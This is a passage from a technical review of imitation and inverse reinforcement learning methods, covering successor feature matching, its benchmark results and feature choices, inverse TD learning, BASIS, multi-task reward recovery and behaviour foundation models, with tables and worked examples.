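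They also conclude that SFM is at least as stable to train as the reinforcement learning algorithm it is built on. This is plausible because SFM has no discriminator, but the lack of one does not prove it. SFM's reward changes with the learner's estimated totals and with the features, whereas an ordinary actor-critic algorithm has a fixed reward. An error in ψ can also affect the policy twice, by distorting the witness and by making the estimated values of actions under that witness wrong.

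## Results of successor feature matching, and which features it needs

In experiments, SFM imitated well despite these possible errors. Jain and colleagues tested it on ten tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, a set of simulated bodies with standard rewards. Two tasks use a cheetah, four use a two-legged walker and four use a quadruped. For each task, they trained a demonstrator with TD3 on the true reward for a million steps. The SFM learner received one recording of the demonstrator's states and then trained for a million steps in the simulator. They repeated every experiment with ten random seeds.

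Every run lasted 1,000 steps, even if the body fell over. The fixed length avoids a known bias in IRL. If a fall ended the run, a learned reward that was always positive would teach the learner to stay upright, whatever the demonstrator did.

### Comparison with five other methods

Two of the five baselines, behaviour cloning and IQ-Learn, also received the demonstrator's actions. IQ-Learn needs no separate reward network because its estimated action values imply a reward for each step, equal to the value of the action minus the discounted value of the next state. In the small world, the demonstrator's value for action a in S is 1.44 and the value of X is 1.6. The implied reward for entering X is therefore 1.44 − 0.9 × 1.6 = 0, which is correct.

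The other three baselines are adversarial and learn from states alone. Moment matching trains a discriminator on single states, while GAIfO, a variant of GAIL, trains one on pairs of consecutive states. OPOLO combines a discriminator with an inverse dynamics model, which predicts the demonstrator's missing actions. Jain and colleagues used the official code for OPOLO but wrote their own versions of GAIfO and moment matching that use the same TD7 optimizer as SFM.

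The table shows the mean return for each task, out of a possible 1,000, with the average over tasks in the last row.

| Task | Behaviour cloning | IQ-Learn | OPOLO | Moment matching | GAIfO | SFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 77 | 1 | 748 | 782 | 777 | 649 |
| Cheetah Walk | 371 | 6 | 919 | 896 | 885 | 945 |
| Quadruped Jump | 151 | 261 | 199 | 489 | 506 | 799 |
| Quadruped Run | 52 | 175 | 292 | 434 | 289 | 672 |
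| Quadruped Stand | 352 | 351 | 379 | 752 | 805 | 942 |
| Quadruped Walk | 119 | 172 | 392 | 845 | 656 | 760 |
| Walker Flip | 40 | 25 | 914 | 249 | 544 | 857 |
| Walker Run | 25 | 22 | 706 | 497 | 691 | 654 |
| Walker Stand | 169 | 181 | 846 | 574 | 810 | 909 |
| Walker Walk | 35 | 25 | 739 | 725 | 793 | 917 |
| Average | 139 | 122 | 613 | 624 | 676 | 810 |

Jain and colleagues report a 16% advantage for SFM in mean normalized return, which measures return relative to a random policy and the demonstrator. SFM's average raw return is 20% higher than GAIfO's.

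SFM had the highest mean return in six tasks. All three adversarial methods clearly beat it on Cheetah Run. OPOLO and GAIfO did better on Walker Run, and OPOLO did better on Walker Flip. Moment matching did better than SFM on Quadruped Walk, but the results of both methods varied so much between seeds that the difference may be due to chance.

SFM's advantage over OPOLO comes almost entirely from the quadruped, where SFM averaged 793 and OPOLO 315. On the other six tasks, SFM averaged 822 and OPOLO 812. Jain and colleagues suspect that OPOLO's inverse dynamics model could not handle the quadruped's more complex movement.

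SFM's return also varied less across seeds. Its standard deviation was below 100 in nine of the ten tasks, whereas GAIfO's was above 190 in eight. This is better evidence that SFM trains stably than its lack of a discriminator is.

IQ-Learn did worse on average than behaviour cloning, but learning from a single recording is hard. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) gave a related method, IQ-MPC, at least 100 recordings per task. IQ-MPC did about as well as the paper's own method on Walker Run, but on Cheetah Run it became unstable after long training and the agent failed.

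The SFM experiments were also favourable in that each demonstrator was a trained network controlling the same simulated body as the learner. They therefore did not test imitation from video, motion capture or a human operator, the main reasons for wanting a method that works without actions. Jain and colleagues also measured only returns. Different gaits with the same speed can earn the same return, so a high return does not show that the learner moved like the demonstrator.

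SFM explores with random noise, which was enough to find rewarding movements in these tasks but may never reach demonstrated states that require a long, precise sequence of actions. Jain and colleagues suggest combining SFM with resets, which start some runs from states in the demonstrations, or with an exploration method that uses successor features.

### A weaker policy optimizer

Some of SFM's success might be due to TD7, the strong reinforcement learning algorithm it uses. Jain and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for SFM, GAIfO and moment matching with TD3, TD7's weaker predecessor.

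| Method | Average with TD7 | Average with TD3 | Quadruped with TD7 | Quadruped with TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFM | 810 | 793 | 793 | 826 |
| GAIfO | 676 | 562 | 564 | 289 |
| Moment matching | 624 | 420 | 630 | 267 |

With TD3, SFM had the highest return in eight tasks and GAIfO in the two cheetah tasks. GAIfO's drop in return came almost entirely from the quadruped tasks, since its average on the other six tasks only fell from 750 to 743. Moment matching's return also fell outside the quadruped tasks, for example from 782 to 440 on Cheetah Run.

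SFM's robustness varied between bodies. Its return fell from 649 to 515 on Cheetah Run and from 945 to 830 on Cheetah Walk, while the quadruped results improved. The version of SFM with a stochastic policy averaged 775, and its lowest return, 501, was also on Cheetah Run.

### Six ways to obtain features

SFM can use any method of learning features, and Jain and colleagues compared six. Three of them train φ together with an auxiliary network h. In every loss except the adversarial one, the averages E are over transitions from the learner's own replay buffer, so the actions are always known.

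- Random features come from a network with random parameters that stay fixed. There is no loss.
- Autoencoder features have to contain enough information for h to reconstruct the state. The loss is E‖h(φ(s)) − s‖².
- Inverse dynamics features let h identify the action that led from one state to the next. The loss is E‖h(φ(s), φ(s′)) − a‖².
- Forward dynamics features let h predict the next state from the current features and the action. The loss is E‖h(φ(s), a) − s′‖².
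- Hilbert features place states so that the distance between them, d(s, g) = ‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖, approximates the number of steps needed to get from s to a randomly chosen state g. The loss is E[ℓ(d(s, g) − 1(s ≠ g) − γd_old(s′, g))], where d_old uses an older copy of φ. The function ℓ squares the error and penalizes overestimates more heavily, which pushes the estimate towards the quickest route.
- Adversarial features separate the learner from the demonstrator as much as possible. The loss is −‖E_π[φ(s)] − E_E[φ(s)]‖², where the averages are over the learner's states and the demonstrator's.

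The Hilbert loss is a form of TD learning that counts each step as 1. For example, if d_old(s′, g) is 4 and γ is 0.99, the target for d(s, g) is 1 + 0.99 × 4 = 4.96.

Averaging the published returns for each body gives these results:

| Features | Cheetah | Quadruped | Walker | All ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward dynamics | 797 | 793 | 834 | 810 |
| Adversarial | 593 | 781 | 750 | 731 |
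| Autoencoder | 762 | 639 | 747 | 707 |
| Inverse dynamics | 765 | 155 | 850 | 555 |
| Random | 654 | 605 | 452 | 553 |
| Hilbert | 681 | 210 | 786 | 534 |

Forward dynamics features did best overall and were the only kind that worked well on all three bodies. Inverse dynamics features were slightly better on the walker but failed on the quadruped, where OPOLO's inverse model apparently failed too. Jain and colleagues note that earlier work also found inverse dynamics hard to learn for the quadruped. They suspect that Hilbert features did worse because the replay data kept changing as the policy improved, which makes temporal distances hard to estimate.

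Adversarial features came second overall and were the best of the six on Quadruped Run, Quadruped Walk and Walker Stand. However, they brought back some of the problems SFM was designed to avoid. They needed a gradient penalty and a decaying learning rate, and on Walker Flip their mean was 565 with a standard deviation of 440 across seeds.

SFM's advantage over the other methods depends on the choice of features. The main comparison uses SFM with forward dynamics features. With autoencoder features, SFM's average of 707 would be only slightly above GAIfO's 676. With random, inverse dynamics or Hilbert features, it would fall below all three adversarial baselines.

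Jain and colleagues identified the best features by comparing returns on the same ten tasks. They also tried three discount factors and reported the one that worked best. An imitator without access to the true reward could not compare returns. Choosing the features with the smallest distance between the learner's and demonstrator's totals would not be reliable either, because constant features can give a distance of zero for any policy.

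### Why random features can work

Random features gave mixed results on the quadruped, although Jain and colleagues describe them as good there and poor on the cheetah and walker. On Quadruped Jump and Quadruped Stand, random features achieved returns of 744 and 914, close to the 799 and 942 for forward dynamics. On Quadruped Run and Quadruped Walk, they reached only 357 and 403, compared with 672 and 760. Their worst result was 244 on Walker Walk, where forward dynamics reached 917.

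The random features worked even though nobody designed or trained them to describe a goal. Matching needs features that distinguish one behaviour from another, and random numbers can often do that.

Suppose a random network computes a single feature in the small world, with value 1.1 at T1, −0.7 at T2, 0.3 at T3, and zero at X and Y. The demonstrator's total is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. A learner that goes to T1 in five runs out of nine and to T2 in the other four has the same total, but it earns 0.9 under the demonstrator's weights instead of 1.44. Such a false match is possible whenever T3's value lies between the other two, which happens with probability 1/3 if the values are independent draws from the same continuous distribution.

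Adding a second random feature, with values −1.2, 0.4 and 0.5 at the three exits, removes the false match, because the mixture's total for this feature is about −0.44 while the demonstrator's is 0.45. The three exits now form a triangle in the plane of the two features, and each mixture of exits is a different point in it. The learner can therefore match both totals only by always going to T3, as the demonstrator does.

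Two random features are enough for three exits unless the exits' feature vectors lie on a line, which has probability zero for continuous random values. A simulated walker has far more possible states than SFM has features, so 128 features cannot distinguish every pair of occupancies, though they can distinguish most. If each state's 128 features were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the mean squared difference between two policies' feature totals would estimate the squared length of the difference in their occupancies, with a standard deviation of 12.5% of that squared length.

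This estimate applies to two policies chosen before drawing the features. A learner searches for policies that make the difference small, so it may find one that differs from the demonstrator in a way the features miss. A real random network also gives similar inputs similar features. A small change in a joint's angle or speed may therefore barely affect the totals, even if it determines whether the body falls. Training on forward dynamics encourages the features to preserve details that affect the next state, which may explain why it helped so much on the walker.

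### A later test on incomplete demonstrations

Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026) reran SFM as a baseline on a different problem in *ConTraIRL*. Each target task combined dynamics, such as a level of friction, with a goal, such as a target speed. Both appeared in the training tasks, but never together. For each target task, the learner saw a random 20% of the states from one demonstration.

In the paper that introduced ConTraIRL, SFM reached 88% to 90% of the demonstrator's return on four simulated bodies, while ConTraIRL reached 93% to 97%. ConTraIRL is adversarial and also relies on complete recordings from the training tasks and on labels for the dynamics, the goal and the stage of the movement. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of matching feature totals.

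SFM performed much worse when the demonstration included fewer states. On HalfCheetah, whose body is similar to the cheetah's in the earlier tests, its normalized return fell from 0.90 with 20% of the states to 0.31 with 10% and 0.05 with 5%. ConTraIRL's return fell from 0.95 to 0.53 and 0.27 over the same range. Gui and colleagues point out that methods based on successor features need complete recordings to estimate the demonstrator's feature totals. A 5% sample contains only about five of the first 100 steps, which carry most of the discounted weight.

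They also tested a simulated robot that feeds a person, gives them a drink or scratches an itch while avoiding obstacles. The two methods were much closer in normalized return (0.61 for SFM and 0.70 for ConTraIRL) than in success rate (31% and 62%).

### Other non-adversarial methods

Several other methods avoid a discriminator, but their published results cannot be compared directly with SFM's. *FOCUS* (Cândido Ramos, Blondé and colleagues, 2026) also imitates from states alone. It compares a short stretch of the learner's behaviour with several segments of the demonstration, using optimal transport to find the pairing of states with the least total mismatch. The learner favours the segments that fit best and adjusts its actions by differentiating the mismatch through the simulator.

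FOCUS learned more efficiently than adversarial methods on locomotion tasks, including a humanoid with 152 simulated muscles. It needs a suitable measure of distance between states, rather than features whose totals identify the demonstrator's behaviour. It also needs a differentiable simulator, whereas SFM needs only the ability to act and observe the result.

*SR-Reward* instead uses the norm of the demonstrator's successor features, ψ(s, a), as the reward. This norm should be large where the demonstrator goes often.

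The length also depends on the features. If the demonstrator in the small world always goes to T1, the successor features for that move have length 1, while accurate successor features for the move to T3 would have length 1.13. The reward would then be higher for an exit the demonstrator never takes. *SR-Reward* reduces this risk by adding noise to recorded states and actions and training the network to give these altered examples lower rewards. But this covers only states and actions near the demonstrations, so the paper recommends the reward mainly for learning from fixed data.

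On four simulated locomotion tasks, a learner using this reward did about as well as behaviour cloning and nearly as well as one using the true reward. It did better than cloning on harder manipulation tasks, scoring 71 against 51 at stacking a cube and 52 against 20 at turning a tap. For each seed, however, *SR-Reward* kept the version of the policy with the highest true return during training, which an imitator without access to the true reward could not do.

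Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, instead recover an explicit reward, in three stages:

1. They train a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise, on the demonstrator's states and actions. It learns how to change an action to make it more likely. If the demonstrator chooses higher-valued actions exponentially more often, these directions give the slope of its action values, and a second network fits values with the same slope.
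2. The slopes do not determine how values compare between states. They therefore add an offset for each state, chosen to keep the implied rewards small and the value of final states at zero.
3. They subtract the discounted value of the next state from each action value to get the reward, as in IQ-Learn.

Training, including that of the diffusion policy, took 41% to 69% less time than the fastest baseline because each stage runs only once. Across six maze and manipulation tasks, the recovered reward had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true reward, compared with 0.53 for IQ-Learn. Chen and colleagues did not test SFM. It has no final reward to compare in this way because its witness shrinks towards zero as the learner's feature totals approach the expert's.

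## Learning features from many demonstrators or from earlier tasks

Successor feature matching learns its features from the learner's own movements. Other methods learn features meant to describe goals, either from the behaviour of many demonstrators who want different things or from earlier tasks whose rewards the learner could observe. These methods return an explicit reward for each demonstrator.

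### One demonstrator and a fixed set of recordings

An early method of this kind had only one demonstrator to learn from. Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features*, wanted to infer what clinicians aim for in intensive care, where a learner has records of past treatment but can't experiment on patients. Their method works entirely from recordings:

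1. Train a network to predict both the demonstrator's action and the next state. The hidden layers that serve both predictions become the features, and the action predictions become the starting policy.
2. Estimate the successor features of the current policy by TD learning on the recordings.
3. Find weights under which the demonstrator's feature totals beat those of the earlier policies by a margin, as in Abbeel and Ng's max-margin algorithm.
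4. Train a new policy for those weights and go back to step 2.

The starting policy has to be close to the demonstrator's, because the recordings show only what followed the demonstrator's own choices. They provide little data for estimating the successor features of a policy that prefers other actions. On the clinical data, the method did not converge without this warm start.

Those data covered 17,898 patients with sepsis. Every four hours, the learner received 46 measurements and chose one of five dose levels of a drug that raises blood pressure. On held-out patients, the final policy matched the clinicians' dose level 79% of the time. Two older batch methods reached 39% and 36% with the same features and starting policy.

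But the starting policy alone matched 80% of the clinicians' choices, so inferring a reward did not improve the predictions. Lee and colleagues argue that their aim was to find a reward that produces the clinicians' behaviour. The 79% match supports the claim that they found one, but it doesn't show that clinicians pursue that particular reward. As a further check, they plotted the reward against three vital signs. It favoured a high dose over none when blood pressure was low, heart rate was high or the platelet count was low, and clinical experts found these patterns sensible.

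### Inverse temporal-difference learning

A single feature equal to the reward would be enough for one demonstrator, but learning from several demonstrators with different goals requires features that can express all of their rewards. *PsiPhi-Learning* (Filos, Lyle and colleagues, 2021) developed inverse temporal-difference (ITD) learning to find such features. Each recording has a label identifying its demonstrator. ITD learns separate successor features ψᵏ and weights wᵏ for each demonstrator k, and one set of features φ shared by all of them.

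The method assumes that demonstrators choose better actions more often, but not always. Demonstrator k takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(ψᵏ(s, a)·wᵏ), a softmax rule. In the small world, a demonstrator with weights (1, 1) goes from X to T3 in 65% of visits, because T3 is worth 1.6 and T1 is worth 1. With weights (2, 2), the share rises to 77%. The length of the weight vector therefore reflects how consistently the demonstrator pursues its goal.

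The first loss fits ψᵏ and wᵏ to the recorded actions:

L_BC = −E[log(exp(ψᵏ(s, a)·wᵏ) / Σ_b exp(ψᵏ(s, b)·wᵏ))],

where the average is over the recordings of demonstrator k and b runs over the possible actions. This is behaviour cloning with action scores of the form ψᵏ·wᵏ.

The second loss links these scores to the shared features. Ordinary TD learning starts from known features and adjusts ψ until it predicts their totals. ITD learning runs the same equation backwards. If ψᵏ gives the total from now on and the total from the next step on, the difference, after discounting, must be the features of the current step:

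L_ITD = E‖ψᵏ(s, a) − φ(s, a) − γψᵏ_old(s′, a′)‖.

The learner alternates between the two losses. The second loss trains φ and adjusts ψᵏ so that all the demonstrators' successor features become totals of the same φ. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights pushes each demonstrator's inferred reward to depend on few features. After training, φ·wᵏ is the inferred reward of demonstrator k. The procedure uses only recordings, with no simulator.

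The cloning loss also keeps the features from collapsing to a constant. If φ were the same everywhere, every action would have the same total reward, and the softmax could not predict the choices of a demonstrator who prefers some actions to others.

With a single demonstrator, one can set the weight to 1, so that ψ becomes the ordinary action value and φ becomes the reward. The method then resembles cascaded supervised IRL, an earlier method that also derives a reward from an action classifier but assumes a single demonstrator who never varies.

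### Shaped features

Theorem 1 of Filos and colleagues describes what the two losses recover. A softmax depends only on the differences between action values in a state, so adding the same number F(s) to all of them changes nothing. The cloning loss therefore determines the demonstrator's action values only up to such an offset, as well as a change of scale. When the second loss subtracts the discounted next value, the offset remains in the reward as

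F(s) − γF(s′).

According to the theorem, φ·wᵏ is demonstrator k's true reward, up to scale and reward shaping. Reward shaping adds a term that telescopes along any path and so leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

In X, for instance, values of 1.6 and 1 predict the same choices as values of 0.6 and 0. If a network learned the second pair, the inferred rewards would be 0.6 for entering T3, 0 for entering T1 and 0.9 for entering X. The return would still be 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.44 for the route to T3 and 0.9 for the route to T1.

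The proof assumes that the second loss can reach zero, which requires the next state and action to be predictable. If the demonstrator sometimes continues from X to T3 and sometimes to T1, no single value of φ for entering X fits both continuations. Minimizing a squared error would give their average, which yields the correct reward of zero for entering X when the values have no offset. The loss as printed in the paper uses the length without squaring it, so minimizing it would fit the more common continuation and give a reward of −0.19. The theorem also requires enough features for one φ to express every demonstrator's reward, and enough data to determine the action probabilities.

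### Testing the inferred rewards

To test ITD learning, Filos and colleagues trained a new reinforcement learning agent on each inferred reward and measured its return under the true reward. A score of 1 means the new agent did as well as the same kind of agent trained on the true reward. In Roundabout, simulated cars leave a roundabout at different exits. In CoinGrid, agents collect coins of different colours in a seven-by-seven grid. In FruitBot, from a suite of procedurally generated games, an agent steers past obstacles and collects fruit using only the screen image.

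| Method | Roundabout | CoinGrid | FruitBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITD learning | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| GAIL | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| SQIL | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.37 |

SQIL is an imitation method that uses reinforcement learning without observing rewards. Each figure is the average of three runs. ITD learning was clearly ahead in Roundabout, but its lead over GAIL in CoinGrid is about the size of the uncertainty. In FruitBot, no method earned much more than a third of the true-reward agent's return, so ITD learning recovered the goal poorly there even though its result was "competitive" with the other methods.

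Filos and colleagues mark the three baselines as using privileged information about which task each demonstration came from. ITD learning has a similar advantage, since a demonstrator's label also identifies the task if each demonstrator performs only one task.

CoinGrid is simple enough to show what the features represent. When the researchers computed them for every square, the first was most active at red coins, the second at green coins and the third at yellow coins, and a fourth also responded to yellow. Weighted sums of these features can therefore reward or penalize any combination of colours. The features were easier to learn because the input already separated the colours into channels. The appendix mentions only demonstrators who collected red or green coins, so it is unclear how the learner acquired features for yellow.

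Filos and colleagues chose the number of features for each environment, using 4 in CoinGrid, 8 in the driving environments and 64 in FruitBot. With too few, performance dropped because the features could not express the differences between the demonstrators' rewards. Adding more than enough barely changed performance, which the researchers attribute to the penalty on the weights.

### ΨΦ-learning

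An agent with its own reward can use the same features. For example, a car on a highway can learn from drivers with other destinations without copying any of them. ΨΦ-learning, the full method of Filos and colleagues, adds such an agent to ITD learning. The agent has its own successor features and weights w. It trains φ both on the demonstrators' behaviour, through the ITD loss, and on its own experience, by making φ·w predict the rewards it receives.

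Training on the agent's rewards also corrects a weakness of features inferred from behaviour alone. Suppose the only shared feature is the shaped reward from the example above, which is 0.9 on entering X, 0.6 at T3 and 0 at T1. No weight on this feature can reproduce the rewards of an agent that receives 1.6 at T3, 1 at T1 and 0 at X. Training φ on those rewards moves it towards values that can reproduce them.

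The agent chooses actions by applying GPI to its own successor features and those of all the demonstrators. This lets it follow a demonstrator's policy in states where that policy would serve the agent's goal, even before its own policy is good. The agent trains two versions of each set of successor features and uses the lower value estimate to guard against overestimation. Filos and colleagues extend the GPI bound to this setting by adding terms for errors in the learned features and successor features.

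They tested the agent in three highway scenarios. When the other cars shared its goal, cloning and SQIL learned fastest and ΨΦ-learning was competitive. When the other cars stood still and gave no useful example, cloning and SQIL did badly, while ΨΦ-learning did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning. When drivers had different preferences for speed, lane and following distance, ΨΦ-learning clearly did best. It also outperformed the baselines in FruitBot, although one of the three agents it watched acted at random. These comparisons again used three runs each.

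The agent's own experience also helped it predict what other drivers would do. In Roundabout, cloning predicted the other drivers' held-out actions with a little over 80% accuracy, and ITD learning alone did about as well. Adding the agent's own experience to ITD learning raised accuracy to about 95%. Filos and colleagues suggest that this experience improved the shared features, which improved the model of the other drivers.

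In a transfer test in CoinGrid, red and green coins were either good or bad in each new task. The table gives the returns after different amounts of additional training on the new task.

| Red and green coins | ΨΦ, no episodes | ΨΦ, one episode | SQIL, no episodes | SQIL, one episode | SQIL, 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both good | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Red good, green bad | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
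| Red bad, green good | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Both bad | −0.4 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |

One episode was enough because the agent only had to fit four weights to the rewards it saw, and its features already separated the colours.

### BASIS: features from practice tasks

BASIS, the method of Abdulhai and colleagues, learns features from rewards before using a demonstration. In practice, these rewards come from tasks that share the demonstrator's environment. ITD learning instead begins by fitting the demonstrators' actions, then derives features from that fit.

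During practice, the agent learns by ordinary reinforcement learning with three losses. The first trains the action values ψ·w to predict the return in each task, using a softmax version of the Bellman equation that suits the later inference. The second trains the features and one weight vector per task to predict the observed rewards:

L_R = E|φ(s, a)·w_k − r|.

The third loss keeps ψ consistent with φ. Abdulhai and colleagues call it an inverse TD loss, but it is an ordinary TD loss because it updates ψ and not φ. They found training more stable when the rewards alone determined φ.

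The learner then faces a new demonstrator whose goal was not among the practice tasks. It starts from the practised ψ and the average of the practice weights. It adjusts both with the same cloning loss as ITD learning, and uses the TD loss to keep ψ consistent with φ. The features stay fixed. Training them further at this stage made little difference in a test in the highway environment.

The demonstrator's choices constrain the weights much more when the features are fixed. Suppose practice in the small world has produced the original two features, and the demonstrator is the one with weights (1, 1) who follows the softmax rule. It goes from X to T3 in 65% of visits, which requires −0.2w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 0.6. It goes from S to X in 59% of its runs, which, with the successor features of its policy, requires 0.784w₁ − 0.435w₂ = 0.349. Only weights of (1, 1) satisfy both equations. The reward cannot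 include a shaping term here because the features already have the right values at every step.

If the practice tasks had weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), the learner would start with w = (0.5, 0.5). It would have to change ψ as well as w, since neither practice policy continues from X as this demonstrator does. Changing w alone is enough only when the successor features learned in practice already fit the demonstrator's behaviour.

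### How well BASIS recovers the reward

Abdulhai and colleagues tested BASIS in two driving environments and in Fruit-Picking, a grid with red, orange and green fruit. Each of the three practice tasks in Fruit-Picking rewarded one type of fruit. The new demonstrator wanted 80% red fruit, 20% orange and no green, a mixture that none of the practice tasks had rewarded. In the highway environment, ten practice tasks varied the target speed, following distance and lane, and the demonstrator had a new combination of these.

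BASIS was compared with three baselines: an earlier IRL method called inverse Q-learning, IQ-Learn, and a version of BASIS that practised on demonstrations instead of rewards. The main measure was the value difference, which is the demonstrator's return minus the learner's under the true reward. In Fruit-Picking, the value difference for BASIS fell to 15 after 10,000 demonstrations. The demonstrator earned 40, so the learner earned about 25, or 63% of that. BASIS did better than all three baselines and overtook their final results with less than a third of the data, but it still fell well short of the demonstrator.

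BASIS needed fewer demonstrations to predict rewards well than to act well. In Fruit-Picking, its mean squared error on rewards was lowest after 100 demonstrations, and was lower than the baselines' error after 1,000. In the highway environment, its error was lower than the baselines' after a single demonstration. The abstract claims accurate inference from fewer than 100 trajectories, which fits these reward errors better than it fits the value difference.

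The squared error also favours BASIS, which learned the scale and timing of rewards in its practice tasks. IQ-Learn and inverse Q-learning had no rewards to learn from, and a reward with a different scale or an added shaping term can lead to the right behaviour but still have a large squared error. The value difference is fairer in this respect, although BASIS still had the benefit of practice.

The BASIS agent also behaved more like the demonstrator. In the highway environment, where the demonstrator preferred the left lane, the BASIS agent showed that preference 80% of the time, compared with 60% for the IQ-Learn agent. Agents trained with the other two methods used the lanes almost equally. In Fruit-Picking, the inverse Q-learning agent gathered all three types of fruit in similar amounts, while the BASIS agent came closest to the demonstrated mixture.

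Two ablations separated the effects of practice and successor features. One version skipped the practice tasks, and the other practised with an ordinary deep Q-network and then cloned the demonstrator. Both did worse than full BASIS in all three environments. But the version without practice matched or beat all three baselines in Fruit-Picking and on the highway. Much of the advantage in those two environments therefore did not come from practice. The version without practice did poorly in the more complex roundabout environment, while the version that practised without successor features beat two of the baselines there, so practice seems to have mattered most in that environment.

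### Labels or practice rewards

ITD learning needs recordings from several demonstrators, including their actions and which demonstrator produced each recording. It needs no rewards or simulator, so it suits logs of human driving. The demonstrators must also have different goals, because the features only have to represent the goals the demonstrators display.

With wrong labels, the inferred goal can be one that nobody has. Suppose one person always goes from X to T1, another always goes from X to T3, and their recordings carry the same label. The combined choices are split evenly between T1 and T3, so the best explanation is an agent that values the two exits equally, for example with weights (4, 1). With correct labels, we would see that each person strongly prefers the exit the other avoids.

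BASIS can learn from a single demonstrator, but someone must first design practice tasks with rewards and provide a simulator. Abdulhai and colleagues name the choice of relevant tasks as the method's main limitation. They consider simulated practice cheaper than collecting demonstrations from people, which is true once the simulator and reward functions exist. This advantage is less helpful in settings such as sepsis treatment, where neither may be available. Even relevant practice tasks may not teach the features that a new demonstrator's goal requires.

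Both methods use a cloning loss, so unlike successor feature matching, they cannot learn from state-only demonstrations. But they learn a separate reward for each demonstrator, which another agent can optimize or a researcher can inspect.

### Newer methods for shared features

Later work also combines shared features with individual weights, but the weights vary for different reasons. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study one demonstrator whose weights change over time, so each moment can be treated as a new demonstrator. They recover the feature functions and the changing weights together from the demonstrator's policy. In their experiment, the true weights drifted at random. Infinitely many sets of features can express the same rewards, so they had to convert the recovered and true weights to a common set before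 comparing them.

*MA-UITD* (2026) extends ITD learning to agents that act in the same scene and affect one another. ΨΦ-learning did not address such interactions when they required strategic reasoning. All agents share the reward features, but each has its own weights, again with a penalty that favours small weights. Because a softmax over every possible action is impractical when actions are continuous, the algorithm samples a few alternative actions for one agent at a time. It trains that agent's parameters with a contrastive loss to distinguish the action taken from these alternatives, then trains the shared features with an inverse TD loss averaged over the agents.

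Another problem is that ITD learning keeps separate successor features for every demonstrator, so the computing resources it needs grow in proportion to the number of demonstrators. In 2021, Filos and colleagues suggested replacing the separate features with a single universal successor features approximator. In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Tran, Wan and colleagues instead use the same k functions of state and action for all demonstrators and give each demonstrator k weights. The weighted sum of the functions is the demonstrator's score for an action, and a softmax over these scores predicts the demonstrator's actions.

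The second stage turns each of the k functions into a reward function by running the Bellman equation backwards once. Any demonstrator's reward is then the sum of these k reward functions, weighted by the weights from the first stage, plus a known offset. The result has the same form as in ITD learning, but a new demonstrator requires only k more weights and no further Bellman calculation.

This saving depends on a stronger assumption. In ITD learning, two demonstrators may have different successor features because they follow different policies. Sharing the action scores ignores that difference. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that rewards built from k features need not lead to action scores built from k functions. They treat the assumption as an approximation and note that one can test it on the observed choices.

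Tran and colleagues also have to remove the offset that a softmax leaves undetermined in each state. To do this, they assume that a chosen average of the rewards for the actions in a state is known and is the same for every demonstrator. In the small world, a plain average over the two exits from X would be 1.3 for weights (1, 1) and 0.9 for weights (1, 0), so the assumption would fail for at least one of them. Tran and colleagues list relaxing this assumption as future work. Their experiments do not test it, because they apply the same normalization to the true rewards before comparing them with the recovered ones.

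Sharing also helps with states that a demonstrator never visits. Suppose one person's recordings never include X. We can learn how the shared functions score T1 and T3 from other people's choices in X, and learn this person's weights from their own choices in other states. Many visits to a state are not enough, because the people who visit it must also differ enough to separate the k functions there.

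Tran and colleagues tested this by deleting recordings. At selected states, they removed data from the demonstrators who contributed most to one direction of variation in the weights. At other states, they removed the same amount without regard to direction. The additional error appeared mainly in the targeted direction and grew as they deleted more. This supports their claim that the mix of demonstrators matters separately from the amount of data.

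The main tests used a four-room grid, a driving task and a simulated recommender system in which users tire of a topic. With 128 demonstrators making 500 decisions each, the researchers measured how well each demonstrator's inferred rewards correlated with the true ones in states the demonstrator had not visited.

| Method | Driving | Four rooms | Recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared action scores | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
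| A separate model per demonstrator | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Four groups of demonstrators | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

The separate models used the same kind of reward calculation, so the comparison shows the effect of pooling fairly directly. Sorting demonstrators into four groups worked just as well for driving but much worse in the other two environments. Separate models also came close to the shared one for driving when each demonstrator supplied 10,000 decisions.

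In the recommender system, Tran and colleagues then made each user's favourite genre harder to find and used the inferred reward to train a policy for the changed system. Their method's return stayed about level as the policy spent more time in states the user had rarely visited. The returns of IQ-Learn and the separate models fell by about 17 percentage points for every additional tenth of the time spent there.

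Going from 8 to 128 demonstrators multiplied the running time by only about 1.8, and at 128 the method was 4 to 13 times faster than separate models. The implementation reaches these speeds by leaving out a correction that differs between demonstrators. The paper's guarantees cover finite worlds and the exact calculation, so they do not apply directly to this implementation. In a comparison in the appendix, leaving out the correction had little or no effect on accuracy.

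The study did not include ITD learning or BASIS, so it does not directly measure progress since 2022. Tran and colleagues used only synthetic environments because they could not check the inferred rewards against true ones elsewhere. They leave validation on real behaviour to future work.

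## Reading the weights off a demonstration with a pre-trained model

Successor feature matching (SFM) trains a new policy for every demonstration. A behaviour foundation model instead learns a large family of policies for one environment in advance, from recorded transitions without rewards. An imitator then only has to pick a policy from the family. Each policy is indexed by a vector z of perhaps 64 to 256 numbers, which is also the weight vector of the reward that the policy is meant to maximize. In *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models*, Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024) inferred z from a single demonstration, in the fastest case within five seconds.

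### Splitting the successor measure in two

The successor measure of a state s and action a gives the expected discounted time that a policy π will spend in any set of states G:

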